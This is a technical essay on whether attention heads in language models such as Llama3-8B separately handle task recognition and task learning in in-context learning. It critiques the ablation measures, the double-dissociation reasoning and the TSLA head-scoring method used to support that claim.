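# Testing whether attention heads separately carry task recognition and task learning in language models

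## Task recognition, task learning and the claim about attention heads

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could translate words or add small numbers after seeing a few worked examples. A prompt for sentiment classification looks like this:

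> The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
>
> A warm, funny and beautifully acted film. Sentiment: positive
>
> I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The two lines that end in a label are demonstrations. The unfinished line is the query, which stops at the colon where the label should go. The labels in the demonstrations, "positive" and "negative", make up the label set. A capable model will usually continue the prompt with "positive".

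That answer is the correct label for this query, and it belongs to the label set, although the model could have produced any of the many thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) in its vocabulary. Researchers call the ability to answer with a label from the set task recognition (TR) and the ability to choose the correct label for the query task learning (TL), though they disagree about the boundary between them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) claim that different attention heads, which are parts of the model, perform TR and TL.

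### How a transformer produces the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called the token's embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

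*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attention head works. The head computes a "value" vector from each token's hidden state, then sums these vectors, weighting each by the current token's attention to it. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the current token's hidden state. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each makes its own addition. Yang and colleagues report most of their results on Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total.

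Because every component adds to the hidden state and none overwrites it, the final hidden state at the last token is a sum:

$$h = e + \sum_{l,k} a_{l,k} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token (the final colon in the example) and $e$ is the colon's embedding. The term $a_{l,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $l$ adds at that position, and $m_l$ is what that layer's MLP adds. The sums run over all layers and heads.

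To choose the next token, the model multiplies $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding. The dot product of a token's unembedding with the final hidden state is the token's logit, its score as a continuation, and the model's top prediction is the token with the highest logit. The choice between the two labels in the example therefore depends on the sign of

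$$(w_{\text{positive}} - w_{\text{negative}}) \cdot h$$

where $w$ stands for a token's unembedding. Since $h$ is a sum, this quantity splits into one term per head and per MLP, plus a term for the embedding. The split is not quite exact in real models, which also rescale the hidden state (layer normalisation) before they compute logits. Elhage and colleagues leave that step out of their formulas, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats the map from hidden state to logits as approximately linear.

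Removing head $k$ of layer $l$ is a well-defined experiment because the head contributes its own term to the sum. In ablation, an experimenter replaces that term with zeros, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt, then lets the model finish the computation with its weights unchanged. Later heads and MLPs compute their outputs from the altered hidden state, so the change in the answer combines the loss of the head's own contribution with the effects of that loss on later components. Inferring what the head was doing from this change requires further argument.

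### Two definitions of task recognition

The division of in-context learning into recognition and learning comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. By task recognition they mean that the model identifies the task from the texts and the labels in the demonstrations, without using the information about which label went with which text, and then applies what pre-training taught it about that task. In symbols, a model that has only this ability satisfies

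$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query, the $x_i$ are the demonstration texts and the $y_i$ their labels. The left side conditions on pairs. The right side conditions on a collection of texts and a separate collection of labels, so dealing the same labels out to the texts in a different order would leave the prediction unchanged. Task learning, for Pan and colleagues, is the ability to pick up a new text-label mapping from the pairs, including one that never occurred in pre-training.

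If someone swaps the two labels in the example, so that the dull film is "positive" and the warm, funny one "negative", a model with only task recognition, in this sense, can still identify the task as sentiment classification from the film reviews and the two label words. It answers "positive" to the query because pre-training linked phrases like "happily watch it again" with that word. This text-label pairing, which the model favours before it sees any demonstration, is the prior mapping. It allows task recognition alone to do better than guessing, which Pan and colleagues found even in small models.

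Yang and colleagues take both terms from Pan and colleagues but define task recognition more narrowly, as recognising the set of candidate labels without using the text-label pairs to work out which one is correct. Task learning is learning the mapping from demonstration texts to labels, which gives the correct label for the query. A model with only task recognition can narrow the label of a film review to "positive" or "negative" but has no basis for choosing between them. Yang and colleagues therefore expect a model without its task-learning heads to guess among the labels, with an expected accuracy of $1/|\mathbb{Y}|$, where $|\mathbb{Y}|$ is the number of labels. This is 50% for the film reviews and averages 40.48% over their seven datasets, of which four have two labels, two have three and one has six.

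They also define both functions in terms of logits. Task learning widens the margin between the correct label and the other labels, while task recognition widens the margin between the label set as a whole and all other tokens. Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the logits at the final colon are 6 for "positive", 4 for "negative" and 7 for "the". Task learning has succeeded in this sense, because "positive" has a higher logit than "negative", but the model outputs "the". If the logits are instead 4 for "positive", 6 for "negative" and 1 for "the", task recognition has succeeded and task learning has failed.

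In the older scheme, the prior mapping is part of task recognition. In the newer one, it is not recognition, because it is more than knowledge of the label set, and by the wording of the definition it is not task learning either, because the model did not learn it from the demonstrations. In practice, however, Yang and colleagues implicitly count it as task learning. Under the logit version, a head that raises "positive" above "negative" because of what pre-training taught about the word "happily" widens the same margin as a head that relies on the demonstrations. The prediction of chance accuracy also supports this reading, because a model that kept its prior mapping would do better than chance on film reviews.

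| | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the answer is "positive" or "negative" | Recognition | Recognition |
| Prior mapping from pre-training | Recognition | Learning (by implication) |
| Mapping learned from the demonstrations | Learning | Learning |
| Accuracy with recognition alone | Above chance where the prior mapping fits the task | Chance |

This matters when one set of findings is used to support the other. Yang and colleagues describe their ablation results as consistent with the conclusions that Pan and colleagues reached by altering prompts. The two sets of findings agree less closely than their shared terms suggest, because a head that carries recognition in the narrow sense may contribute nothing to the above-chance accuracy that Pan and colleagues attribute to recognition. Pan and colleagues also don't regard their own boundary between recognition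 and learning as firm. They allow that a model given arbitrary labels such as numbers may be relating the pattern in the demonstrations to concepts it already has, which one could call an advanced form of task recognition.

### Heads already linked to in-context learning

Before Yang and colleagues, other researchers had traced in-context learning to particular heads. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them, so after a sequence A B … A it makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines such heads by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. In the film-review prompt, "negative" and "positive" follow the earlier colons. An induction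 head at the final colon would attend to both and raise both logits, which helps keep the answer inside the label set but does little to choose between the labels. This fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that induction heads serve mainly task recognition.

Function-vector heads are attention heads whose averaged outputs encode a task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) average the outputs of a few such heads over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and add the averages together. When they insert this vector while the model processes a prompt with no demonstrations, the model still tends to do the task. The vector often encodes the words that the task allows as answers, but Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working vector from that information alone, so these heads seem to carry more than the set of allowed answers. The heads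 may not form a uniform group, since *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into heads that support the answer and heads that suppress it.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head in 12 models and finds that they overlap little. It also traces part of the dispute over which kind matters more to different uses of the phrase "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues use it for the general fall in a model's prediction error as a text goes on, which they measure by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt use it for doing a specific task from a few demonstrations, which is also its meaning in the claim about TR and TL heads.

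### The claim in three parts

Yang and colleagues write that their TR and TL heads "independently and effectively capture" the two components of in-context learning. "TR heads" and "TL heads" are names for whatever heads a scoring method ranks highest for each function, so the names themselves state a hypothesis. The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Causal role: changing the outputs of these heads changes the model's answers.
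2. Specialisation: the TR heads serve recognition and the TL heads serve learning.
3. Separate control: an experimenter can disturb either function and leave the other working.

Heads could have a causal role without being specialised. For example, at the final colon, a head might attend to the label of whichever demonstration most resembles the query and copy that label. Its attention picks the right label and its copying keeps the answer within the label set, so one head does both jobs. The architecture allows this. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head performs two separable operations, one determining where it takes information from and the other determining what it takes and writes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) draws a roughly similar line between the keys of a label token (the vectors that determine how much attention the token receives) and its values (the vectors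 that heads copy from it). If in-context learning divides in that way, a single head can contain both parts, and sorting whole heads into two groups will miss the division.

Even if the heads are specialised, it may not be possible to control TR and TL separately. The TL heads might be able to compare "positive" with "negative" only after the TR heads have added the label set to the hidden state. Removing the TR heads would then stop both TR and TL, even though each group of heads has its own function.

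Researchers usually measure the effect of an ablation by accuracy, which works well for testing whether the ablated heads have a causal role in a task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and fell substantially but stayed above chance in a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the induction heads mattered for the task, but it doesn't show what they contributed.

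Accuracy alone is not enough to show that heads specialise, because it counts every wrong answer alike. Suppose a model answers 100 two-label queries correctly. Removing one group of heads might leave it answering 50 correctly and the other 50 with irrelevant words such as "the". Removing a different group might leave it answering every query with "positive" or "negative", but at random. Accuracy is about 50% in both cases. In the first case, the model has partly lost the label set but can still tell good reviews from bad. In the second, it has kept the label set but lost the mapping from reviews to labels. Removing a group of heads that did a little of each job could also reduce accuracy to 50%.

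The same ambiguity makes accuracy a poor test of separate control, which requires evidence that one function survived while the other failed. An answer outside the label set is always wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers inside the set. Damage to task recognition will therefore lower accuracy even if the model's preference between the labels is intact, and an experimenter cannot tell from a low score whether task learning survived. To find out, the experimenter has to record which wrong answers the model gave and how it ranked the labels against each other.

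## What results would show separate control, and how to measure them

Separate control takes two results. Removing the TR heads should push answers out of the label set without disturbing the model's preference among the labels. Removing the TL heads should disturb that preference without pushing answers out of the set. An experimenter who writes this down beforehand, with a prediction for a control, lets the data contradict it:

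| Heads removed | Share of answers in the label set | Choice among the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TR heads | Falls | As accurate as before |
| TL heads | As high as before | Falls to chance |
| Equal number of random heads | As high as before | As accurate as before |

Yang and colleagues predict less for the TR heads than the table includes. They expect removing these heads to lower both accuracy and the TR ratio (the share of predictions that fall in the label set), but they make no prediction about the choice among the labels. Damage to the whole model would also lower both measures. Their prediction for the TL heads matches the table.

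A drop in accuracy may fail a significance test only because the experiment used too few prompts, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that the model performs as before. It is safer to choose in advance the largest drop that still counts as no damage, such as five percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below it.

### Measures based on the model's answers

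Suppose an experimenter runs $m$ prompts. For prompt $i$, let $z_i(t)$ be the logit of token $t$, $y_i^*$ the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. With $\mathbb{Y}$ as the label set, accuracy $A$ and the TR ratio $R$ are

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \in \mathbb{Y}]$$

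where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because $A$ cannot exceed $R$, lost recognition always looks like lost accuracy. In the vocabulary of Sternberg (2001), in *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures*, accuracy is a composite measure, because both functions contribute to it.

$R$ is a narrow measure of recognition. A model that answers "positive" to every film review scores 1, and a model that answers "good" scores 0, although "good" suggests the model has identified the task. A high $R$ also doesn't always depend on the demonstrations. In three of the seven datasets Yang and colleagues use, the template lists the options in the query itself (for example, "True or false?"), so the model could find the label set there.

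Dividing $A$ by $R$ gives accuracy within the label set, the share of in-set answers that are correct. If removing the TR heads does not affect task learning, $A/R$ should stay near its baseline. But $A/R$ excludes every prompt on which the model answered outside the set. The ablation determines which prompts remain, so they are not a random sample and may be unusually easy or hard. There may also be few of them. Yang and colleagues use at most 1,000 test prompts per dataset. With 1,000 prompts, an $R$ of 0.20 would leave 200, enough to estimate an $A/R$ of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.03. An $R$ of 0.02 would leave only 20, raising the standard error to 0.10.

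Forced-choice accuracy avoids the selection. It compares only the logits of the labels, and does so on every prompt:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{y \in \mathbb{Y}} z_i(y) = y_i^*\Big]$$

When the model's answer is already a label, the forced choice is the same as the answer. $F$ therefore equals $A$ plus the share of prompts on which the model answered outside the set but still ranked the correct label above the others. This gives the bounds

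$$A \le F \le A + (1 - R)$$

which are wide when $R$ is low. If $A$ is 0.14 and $R$ is 0.20, $F$ could be anything from 0.14 to 0.94. Nobody can recover it from published values of $A$ and $R$. It has to come from the logits.

Chance for $F$ is $1/|\mathbb{Y}|$ if the model guesses evenly among the labels. It can be higher if the model favours a label that is also more common in the test set. For example, a model that ranks "positive" first on every prompt gets an $F$ of 0.70 when 70% of the test reviews are positive, even though its choice doesn't depend on the query. Shuffling the correct labels among the prompts and recomputing $F$ shows what score to expect from choices unrelated to the query.

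Averages over datasets can also mislead. Suppose one dataset has two labels and another has six, and after an ablation the model answers inside the label set on 40% of the two-label prompts and none of the six-label prompts. If it guesses among the labels, $A$ is 0.20 on the first dataset and 0 on the second. The averages are then $R = 0.20$ and $A = 0.10$, so $A/R$ is 0.50. The average of the two chance levels is only 0.33, so pure guessing looks like surviving task learning. Comparing each dataset with its own chance level before averaging avoids this error.

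### Logit margins

$A$, $R$ and $F$ record which logit is highest and ignore by how much, so they miss any weakening too small to change the ranking. Two margins, both of which Yang and colleagues use, fill this gap. The label-set margin is the lead of the best label over the best token outside the set:

$$M^{\text{set}}_i = \max_{y \in \mathbb{Y}} z_i(y) - \max_{t \notin \mathbb{Y}} z_i(t)$$

The correct-label margin is the average lead of the correct label over the others:

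$$M^{\text{correct}}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{Y}|-1} \sum_{y \in \mathbb{Y},\, y \neq y_i^*} \big( z_i(y_i^*) - z_i(y) \big)$$

With logits of 6 for "positive" (the correct label), 4 for "negative" and 7 for "the", the label-set margin is −1 and the correct-label margin is 2. Ties aside, $R$ is the share of prompts with a positive label-set margin. With two labels, $F$ is the share with a positive correct-label margin. With three or more, the correct-label margin can be positive even when a wrong label has the highest logit, because the margin averages over the wrong labels. For example, if "true" is correct and the logits are 4 for "true", 5 for "maybe" and 0 for "false", the margin is 1.5 even though "maybe" has a higher logit than "true". Subtracting the highest wrong-label logit instead of the average avoids this problem.

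Yang and colleagues used the two margins to trace how the answer forms from layer to layer in an intact model. The correct-label margin starts near zero and turns positive after only a few layers. The label-set margin is strongly negative in early layers and turns positive much later. The correct label thus outranks the other labels before any label outranks unrelated words, which counts against the idea that the model must settle on the label set before choosing within it. Ablation would be stronger evidence, because the layer-by-layer result shows only the order of two events, and the logits of an intermediate hidden state may not correspond to anything that later layers use.

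### A worked example

Suppose an intact model always answers inside the label set and is right 70% of the time, and that chance is 0.405, roughly the average for Yang and colleagues' seven datasets. These hypothetical figures show what three kinds of damage would look like:

| | $A$ | $R$ | $A/R$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clean loss of recognition | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
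| Clean loss of learning | 0.405 | 1.00 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| General damage | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the clean loss of recognition, 80% of the answers fall outside the label set, but the model still ranks the labels as accurately as before, so accuracy is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. In the case of general damage, 80% of the answers also fall outside the set, and the model guesses among the labels, so accuracy is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

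These two cases look alike when $A$ and $R$ are read separately, because in both, accuracy collapses and the TR ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.20. Either result would confirm Yang and colleagues' prediction for the TR heads, but only the clean loss would support separate control. The cases differ in $A/R$, which is 0.70 for the clean loss and 0.40 for the other.

The values in the $F$ column are based on the assumption that the model chooses labels equally well whether it answers inside or outside the set, which may be false. Suppose the model answers inside the set on 200 of 1,000 prompts and gets 140 right, as in the clean loss of recognition. If it ranks the correct label first on only 320 of the other 800, $F$ is 0.46 and task learning is nearly gone, but $A/R$ is still 0.70 because the 200 surviving prompts happened to be easy. The opposite can also happen. If the model gets only 80 of the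 200 right, $A/R$ is 0.40, which looks like guessing, but if it ranks the correct label first on 620 of the other 800, $F$ is 0.70 and task learning is intact.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the prediction table a double dissociation. One patient performs normally on task I and poorly on task II, while a second patient, with damage at a different site in the brain, shows the reverse. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined it in 1955.

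Two patients with memory disorders show why the reverse pattern matters. After surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the leading model of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, because HM could have lost something else that long-term memory needs. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. When given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new word pairs normally. He should not have been able to do this if long-term memory depended on short-term memory, so psychologists turned to models with a separate route into long-term memory.

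The same reasoning applies to attention heads. If removing the TL heads disrupts the model's choice among the labels but leaves $R$ intact, task learning may still depend on task recognition, just as long-term memory seemed to depend on short-term memory after the case of patient HM. We can rule out that dependence only if the model still chooses correctly among the labels after we remove the TR heads.

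A one-way dissociation may also reflect a difference in difficulty. Suppose that on a typical prompt the labels lead all other tokens by 6 logits, while the correct label leads the wrong one by 1. A disturbance anywhere in the model that shifted the logits by about 2 would reverse many choices between labels, but the model would still almost always answer with a label. The result would look like a loss of task learning, even though nothing specific to task learning had failed.

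A double dissociation does not automatically escape this problem. Davies sets out an argument by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that two levels of damage to a single system can leave one patient better at task I and the other better at task II. $R$ and $F$ are especially prone to this because they bottom out at different levels. Mild damage might give $R = 1.00$ and $F = 0.50$, and severe damage to the same system $R = 0.10$ and $F = 0.405$. $R$ is higher than $F$ in the mild case and lower in the severe case, even though both measures only got worse. Shallice's solution is to compare the patients on each task, instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. For the heads, this means

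$$R_{-\text{TL}} > R_{-\text{TR}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{-\text{TR}} > F_{-\text{TL}}$$

where the subscript names the heads removed. The clean losses in the worked example pass this test, since 1.00 exceeds 0.20 and 0.70 exceeds 0.405. If removing the TR heads causes general damage instead, the second inequality fails, at 0.40 against 0.405.

Accuracy ($A$) cannot replace $F$ here. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.14 after the clean loss of recognition and 0.405 after the clean loss of learning, so removing the TR heads lowers both $A$ and $R$ more than removing the TL heads does, and the results never cross. This happens whenever removing the TR heads pushes $R$ below chance, because $A$ cannot exceed $R$. Yang and colleagues report an $R$ of about 0.20 after removing the TR heads, so their values of $A$ and $R$ cannot show a double dissociation in Shallice's sense, even if the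 two sets of heads have fully separate functions.

A double dissociation needs four numbers, one for each combination of two interventions and two measures. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) claims a double dissociation but reports only two of the four. Replacing the late MLP outputs on a prompt that paired names with sports with those from a prompt that paired names with foods shifted the model's predictions towards foods in 100% of trials. Replacing the whole hidden state at one layer, on a prompt in which Tim went with tennis, with that from a prompt in which he went with basketball made the model answer "basketball" in 62% of cases. Kim concludes that recognising the type of task and binding particular inputs to outputs are separate mechanisms. But the two percentages are also compatible with a single mechanism, because the experiment applied each measure to only one of the interventions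 and the measures differ in strictness. Any shift towards food words counts as success for the MLP outputs, whereas the hidden state has to produce one exact answer. The hidden state also includes what the MLPs have added to it.

### What a double dissociation can establish

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. This depends on how performance varies with the state of the process. Suppose $R$ and $F$ both depend on a single quantity $p$, such as how much working capacity the model has left, and neither ever falls as $p$ rises. Then $R_{-\text{TL}} > R_{-\text{TR}}$ implies that $p$ is higher without the TL heads than without the TR heads, and $F_{-\text{TR}} > F_{-\text{TL}}$ implies the reverse. These cannot both be true, so a single process of this kind cannot produce the crossed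 result.

A single process can produce a crossing if it helps one measure and hurts the other. Let $p$ be the strength with which the model copies labels from the demonstrations, whatever the query. Stronger copying keeps more answers in the label set, which raises $R$, but it may also outweigh the evidence about which label fits, which would lower $F$. Two ablations that changed only $p$ could then produce a perfect crossing.

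Dunn and Kirsner's stricter criterion, the reversed association, deals with this case. It requires one pair of conditions in which the two measures move in opposite directions and another in which they move together. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) restate the proof in *Beyond Existence*. If both measures depend on a single process, and each only rises or only falls as that process increases, they must always move together or always move in opposite directions. Observing both patterns therefore rules out a single process. For the heads, the opposite movement would come from the TR and TL ablations, and the joint movement from a condition that harms both functions, such as removing a large random set of heads.

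Even a reversed association shows only that there are at least two processes. It does not show that they are functionally independent, meaning that the state of one does not fix the state of the other. Dunn and Kirsner claimed that it did, but Kadlec and van Rooij give a counter-example. In it, performance on one task is $p_1 + p_2$, and the first process fixes the second through $p_2 = -p_1^2$, so performance is $p_1 - p_1^2$. If performance on another task rises steadily with $p_1$, both performances rise until $p_1$ reaches 0.5, after which the first falls while the other keeps rising. This reversed association occurs even though one process fully determines the other.

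Other critics accept that the two tasks differ in some way but deny that they must therefore rely on separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, but people digest both foods in the same system, and the difference lies in a few chemical steps within it. Similarly, the top 3% of heads in Llama3-8B is about 30 heads, so a double dissociation between two such groups would not show how the model uses its other heads or its MLPs.

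According to *Commentary on Thomas*, Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) describes an artificial neural network that learned to map written words to meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, though neither set of connections was dedicated to one kind of word. Attention heads could similarly each contribute to both task recognition and task learning in different proportions, which might allow a good deal of separate control with only partial specialisation.

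The two groups of heads might be the ends of a continuum. Davies quotes Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each patient sees where the other cannot, but the cells responsible are neighbours in one continuous map rather than two separate systems. TR and TL scores are also continuous, and an experimenter who removes only the highest-ranking heads on each score learns little about the mixed heads in between.

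Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are just the extremes of a bell curve of performance after damage. In Plaut's network, too, some random lesions to either set of connections produced the deficit usually associated with the other. This objection is weaker against head ablation if the experimenter picks the heads by a score before removing them, but it applies fully if the experimenter tries many groups of heads and reports the pair with the clearest dissociation.

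Davies argues that neuropsychologists infer separate components from a double dissociation as the best available explanation, not as a proof, since no evidence in any empirical science entails the theory that explains it. The finding shifts support between competing theories, as KF's case did. Chater's position is similar. Although he rejects double dissociation as a general principle for discovering cognitive structure, he allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

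On this view, the crossed result would be strong evidence against the explanation that removing TR heads simply does more damage than removing TL heads. It would be much weaker evidence against shared machinery with a few specialised parts, or against heads that mix the two functions in different proportions.

The method also has some advantages in language models that it lacks in patients. Davies notes that neuropsychologists must assume that all healthy minds share one functional architecture, because they compare people with different injuries. An experimenter can perform both ablations on the same model, knows exactly which heads are missing and can put them back. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes components and adds none. This holds for an ablated model's weights, but its later layers may partly compensate for the loss.

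### Separable and independent

Yang and colleagues use "separable" and "independent" almost interchangeably. In their paper, they explain separability as being able to control task recognition (TR) and task learning (TL) independently. In their conference slides, they say the low overlap between TR and TL heads matches "functional independence". But separability and independence are different properties, and different results would refute each one.

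Two groups of heads control recognition and learning separately if removing each group harms one function and spares the other. This claim is refuted if removing the TR heads lowers $F$, or removing the TL heads lowers $R$, by more than the tolerance set in advance. Either result refutes the claim only for the heads tested, since a better way of choosing heads might still find two groups that pass.

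Independence adds a condition: the effect of removing one group must not depend on whether the other is present. Testing this takes a fourth condition, in which both groups are missing. If the effects are independent, then

$$R_{-\text{TR},-\text{TL}} - R_{-\text{TR}} = R_{-\text{TL}} - R_{0}$$

where $R_0$ is the value with no heads removed, and the same should hold for $F$. In the worked example, removing the TL heads alone leaves $R$ at 1.00, so removing them after the TR heads should leave it at 0.20. If it fell to 0.02 instead, the TL heads must have been keeping some answers in the label set once the TR heads were gone. The functions would be separable, because each single ablation was selective, but they would not be independent. Low overlap between the two lists of heads cannot exclude this, because it shows only that the groups have different members.

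The equation is less reliable near the limits of a measure. $R$ cannot fall below zero, and $F$ can fall little further once the model is guessing, so a second ablation may seem to have no effect only because the first has already lowered the measure about as far as it can go. The logit margins have no such floor, so they are better for this test.

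## Choosing the heads to test

Before removing any heads, an experimenter needs a rule for deciding which ones count as task recognition (TR) heads and which as task learning (TL) heads. Yang and colleagues' rule, Task Subspace Logit Attribution (TSLA), gives each head a TR score and a TL score based on its output at the final token in an intact model. The top 3% of heads on each score become the TR heads and the TL heads.

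### How TSLA scores a head

The experimenter gives the model a prompt with eight demonstrations and a query, and records $a$, the vector that the head adds to the hidden state at the final token.

The next step is to put the unembeddings of the labels side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$. These columns span the task subspace. With two labels it is a plane inside the space of hidden states, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama3-8B. The projection matrix

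$$P = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

picks out the part of $a$ that lies in the task subspace. The remainder is perpendicular to every label's unembedding, so it adds nothing directly to any label's logit. The TR score is the length of the part inside:

$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert_2$$

The TL score is the head's average contribution to the gap between the correct label and the others, divided by the TR score:

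$$\text{TL}(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathbb{Y}|-1}\sum_{y \in \mathbb{Y},\, y \neq y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)}{\lVert P a \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the head's term in the correct-label margin. Dividing it by the TR score gives the proportion of the head's output in the task subspace that goes towards separating the correct label from the rest.

Yang and colleagues compute both scores on prompts built from the first 50 queries of a dataset, sum each score over the prompts and rank the heads. Summing helps the TL score because a head then has to push towards different labels on different queries to score well. A head that pushes towards "positive" on every film review gains on the positive reviews and loses on the negative ones, so its total is near zero if the 50 reviews are balanced.

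### A toy calculation

Suppose hidden states have three dimensions and there are two labels, whose unembeddings are perpendicular and have length 1. The first axis is the correct label's unembedding, the second is the wrong label's, and the third lies outside the task subspace. The first two coordinates of a head's output are then the amounts the head adds to the two labels' logits.

| Head output | TR score | TL score | Added to the correct label | Added to both labels, summed | Added to the gap |
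|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| (−3, −3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 0.45 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (0.3, −0.3, 1) | 0.42 | 1.41 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (3, −3, 0) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The TR score does not depend on the sign of a head's output, so a list of TR heads can include heads that work against recognition. For example, the outputs (3, 3, 0) and (−3, −3, 0) have the same TR score, although the first promotes both labels and the second suppresses them.

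The TL score does not depend on the size of a head's output. The output (0.3, −0.3, 1) scores 1.41 and (4, 2, 0) scores only 0.45, even though (4, 2, 0) widens the logit gap more than three times as much. A list of TL heads can therefore include heads whose outputs are too small to affect the answer.

The score of 1.41 also falls outside the range of −1 to 1 that Yang and colleagues give for the TL score. That range is guaranteed only if the average difference between the correct label's unembedding and those of the other labels has a length of at most 1. With two labels the mistake is harmless, because that length rescales every head's score by the same factor.

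The last row matters more. A head that writes (3, −3, 0) does nothing but choose between the labels, yet it has as high a TR score as (3, 3, 0). To see why, let $s$ be the head's summed contribution to the two logits and $g$ its contribution to the gap. In the toy case,

$$\text{TR} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + g^2}{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\, g}{\sqrt{s^2 + g^2}}$$

Recognition should mean raising the label set as a whole, which corresponds to a large positive $s$. But the TR score mixes $s$ with $g$, so it measures a head's total activity in the task subspace. If two heads widen the gap equally, the one with the larger $s$ gets a higher TR score and a lower TL score. Some of the difference between the two rankings therefore comes from the scoring formulas, regardless of what the model does.

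### What Theorem 1 guarantees

A long projection onto the task subspace could mean that the head writes specifically about the task, or only that it writes a lot. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the first reading. It assumes $n$ subspaces, the task subspace among them, that unembedding vectors span and that have as many dimensions as there are labels. It also assumes that these subspaces are independent random draws from all the subspaces of that size. If a head has TR score $\gamma$, then its output has a longer projection onto the task subspace than onto any of the others with probability at least

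$$1 - (n-1)\left(1 - I_{(\gamma / \lVert a \rVert)^2}\left(\tfrac{r}{2}, \tfrac{d-r}{2}\right)\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, and $I$ is a function (the regularised incomplete beta function) that rises from 0 to 1 as $\gamma / \lVert a \rVert$ does.

A random plane in 4,096 dimensions captures very little of a given vector. If the task subspace captures much more of a head's output than that, a random rival is unlikely to match it. Multiplying the small probability of a match by $n-1$ accounts for the number of rivals.

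The guarantee becomes much stronger with a small increase in the share of a head's output that lies in the task subspace. For example, with two labels, the rivals can be all pairs of tokens in Llama3-8B's vocabulary, about 8 billion pairs. The bound is then below zero, and so uninformative, if 10% of the length of the head's output lies in the subspace, but above 99.8% if 12% does.

But these percentages are values of $\gamma / \lVert a \rVert$, whereas the ranking uses $\gamma$ alone. A head with an output of length 100 and a task-subspace component of length 5 therefore ranks above a head with an output of length 10 and a component of length 4, even though the theorem supports only the second head.

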